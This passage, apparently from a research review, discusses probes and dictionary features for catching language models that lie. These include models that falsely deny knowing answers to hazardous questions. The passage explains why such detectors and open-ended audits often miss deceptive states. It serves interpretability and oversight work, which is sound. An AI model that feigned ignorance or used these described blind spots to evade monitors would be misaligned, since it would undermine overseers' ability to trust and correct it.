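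*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that more flexible detectors helped with this only in some cases, while logistic regression remained highly competitive and was often the most stable. It also compared lies that fabricate, exaggerate or omit something, and found no fixed order of difficulty. Mixing the three kinds in training did not automatically help and may have blurred the signal.

Restricting a probe to the right subspace can be more useful than giving it a curved boundary. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked models to play harmful and harmless characters and found the main components of the resulting vectors. Across ten datasets, probes that used only these components generalised better than probes that used the full activation. Leaving out most of the activation presumably removed clues that worked in one dataset but not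 in others.

Finding the subspace in advance is still difficult. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a few principal components carried almost as much information about a new domain as a probe trained on that domain could extract. But ranking components by how well they separated honest from deceptive examples did not reliably identify the useful ones. A language model that judged the components by reading their most activating texts only partly recovered the useful set.

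A detector with a high AUROC can also fail in practice, because an alarm needs a threshold as well as a direction. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. The benchmark's hardest dataset contains replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it.

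On these lies, the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies. This can happen if scores shift across the whole dataset. For example, if honest replies score −3, lies score −1 and the threshold is 0, the probe ranks every lie above every honest reply but flags none of them.

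Some of these lies use the same words as honest denials, so a detector has to pick up whether the model can answer the question. Al Zami and colleagues built a "knowledge direction" from 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denials after every question, so the wording could not separate the two groups, and took the difference between the groups' average activations. This direction distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

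A lie of this kind combines two simpler properties, neither of which needs to be multidimensional: the reply denies knowledge, and the model has that knowledge. An auditor can look for the combination by adding a reading for each property, which again amounts to reading along a single direction. Al Zami and colleagues added their knowledge direction to one based on deceptive personas. The sum ranked lies better than a trained probe at the same depth on all four models, though both were near chance on Qwen.

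When the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of each dataset's honest replies, however, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any model. The best result was 47 per cent. If a million replies contained 100 lies, a detector with that performance would catch 47 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Such a detector could be used to select replies for closer inspection, but not to certify a model as honest.

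These failures come from benchmark tests and have several plausible causes, including narrow training data, changes in wording and badly placed thresholds. Attributing them to curved features would require evidence that a detector designed for the curve would have caught the missed lies.

### Searching for something nobody has named

In an open-ended search, the auditor doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. They therefore have no examples to train a probe on and must rely on the units the dictionary provides. How the dictionary divides a concept can then determine whether anyone notices it.

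Suppose a concept occurs in one token in 10,000, and a dictionary divides its occurrences evenly among 32 elements, with one element active each time. In a sample of a million tokens, the concept appears about 100 times, but each element fires about three times. An auditor who requires ten examples before trusting a label would discard a typical element, even though the whole concept meets the requirement.

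The labels that elements receive may be misleadingly narrow. A general tendency to conceal information might appear as separate elements for evasive answers about money, excuses in fiction and denials in customer service. Each label would fit the texts in which its element fires, but a search for "concealment" might find none of the three elements.

In Dalili and Mahdavi's example, a tool spread the month names across 77 standard elements. The 12 with the largest contributions accounted for only 28 per cent of the total activation, while two of the eight subspace blocks accounted for 67 per cent of the total strength. Someone who knows the months can find the scattered elements by searching for each name, but they can't do this for an unknown concept.

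Comparing two versions of a model has the same problem. Suppose further training doubles the frequency of the tiled concept, from 100 to 200 occurrences in a million tokens. If the occurrences are independent, this increase is nearly six standard deviations. For one of the 32 elements, the increase from about three to six is only one standard deviation, which would not stand out among tens of thousands of other elements.

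An auditor can reduce this loss by grouping elements that fire in related contexts or by using a tool with larger units. But with larger units, one label can cover both harmless and dangerous states. For example, a block labelled "emotional tone" might be active in nearly every conversation, and only the activation's position within the block would reveal hostility. The auditor would then have to examine how activations are distributed inside the block as well as how often it fires.

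Even a correctly labelled element may not fire on many of the texts that contain its concept. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish specificity, how often the concept is present when an element fires, from sensitivity, how often the element fires when the concept is present. Reading an element's most activating texts measures only specificity. To estimate sensitivity, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find texts about a given concept among 160,000 snippets and checked whether the element fired on them.

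The labels described the elements imperfectly, and there was some evidence that several elements together represented a broad topic. Tiling would produce this pattern, but so would separate features for related subjects. The researchers were unsure whether shared representation could explain all the gaps.

A dictionary can also lack a concept altogether. Anthropic's dictionary of 13 million features included some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops there. Olah inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare. A dangerous concept could be among the missing ones even if it were one-dimensional.

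This limits the hope of Elhage and colleagues that a complete list of features would let researchers rule out any connected with deception. Finding such a feature gives an auditor something to test, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. Auditors could make a negative result more informative by planting a behaviour in a test model, giving its states a known shape and measuring how often a search team finds it. They could then repeat the search with the behaviour represented along one direction, around a circle and in several separate directions to see how much the shape affects what the team misses.
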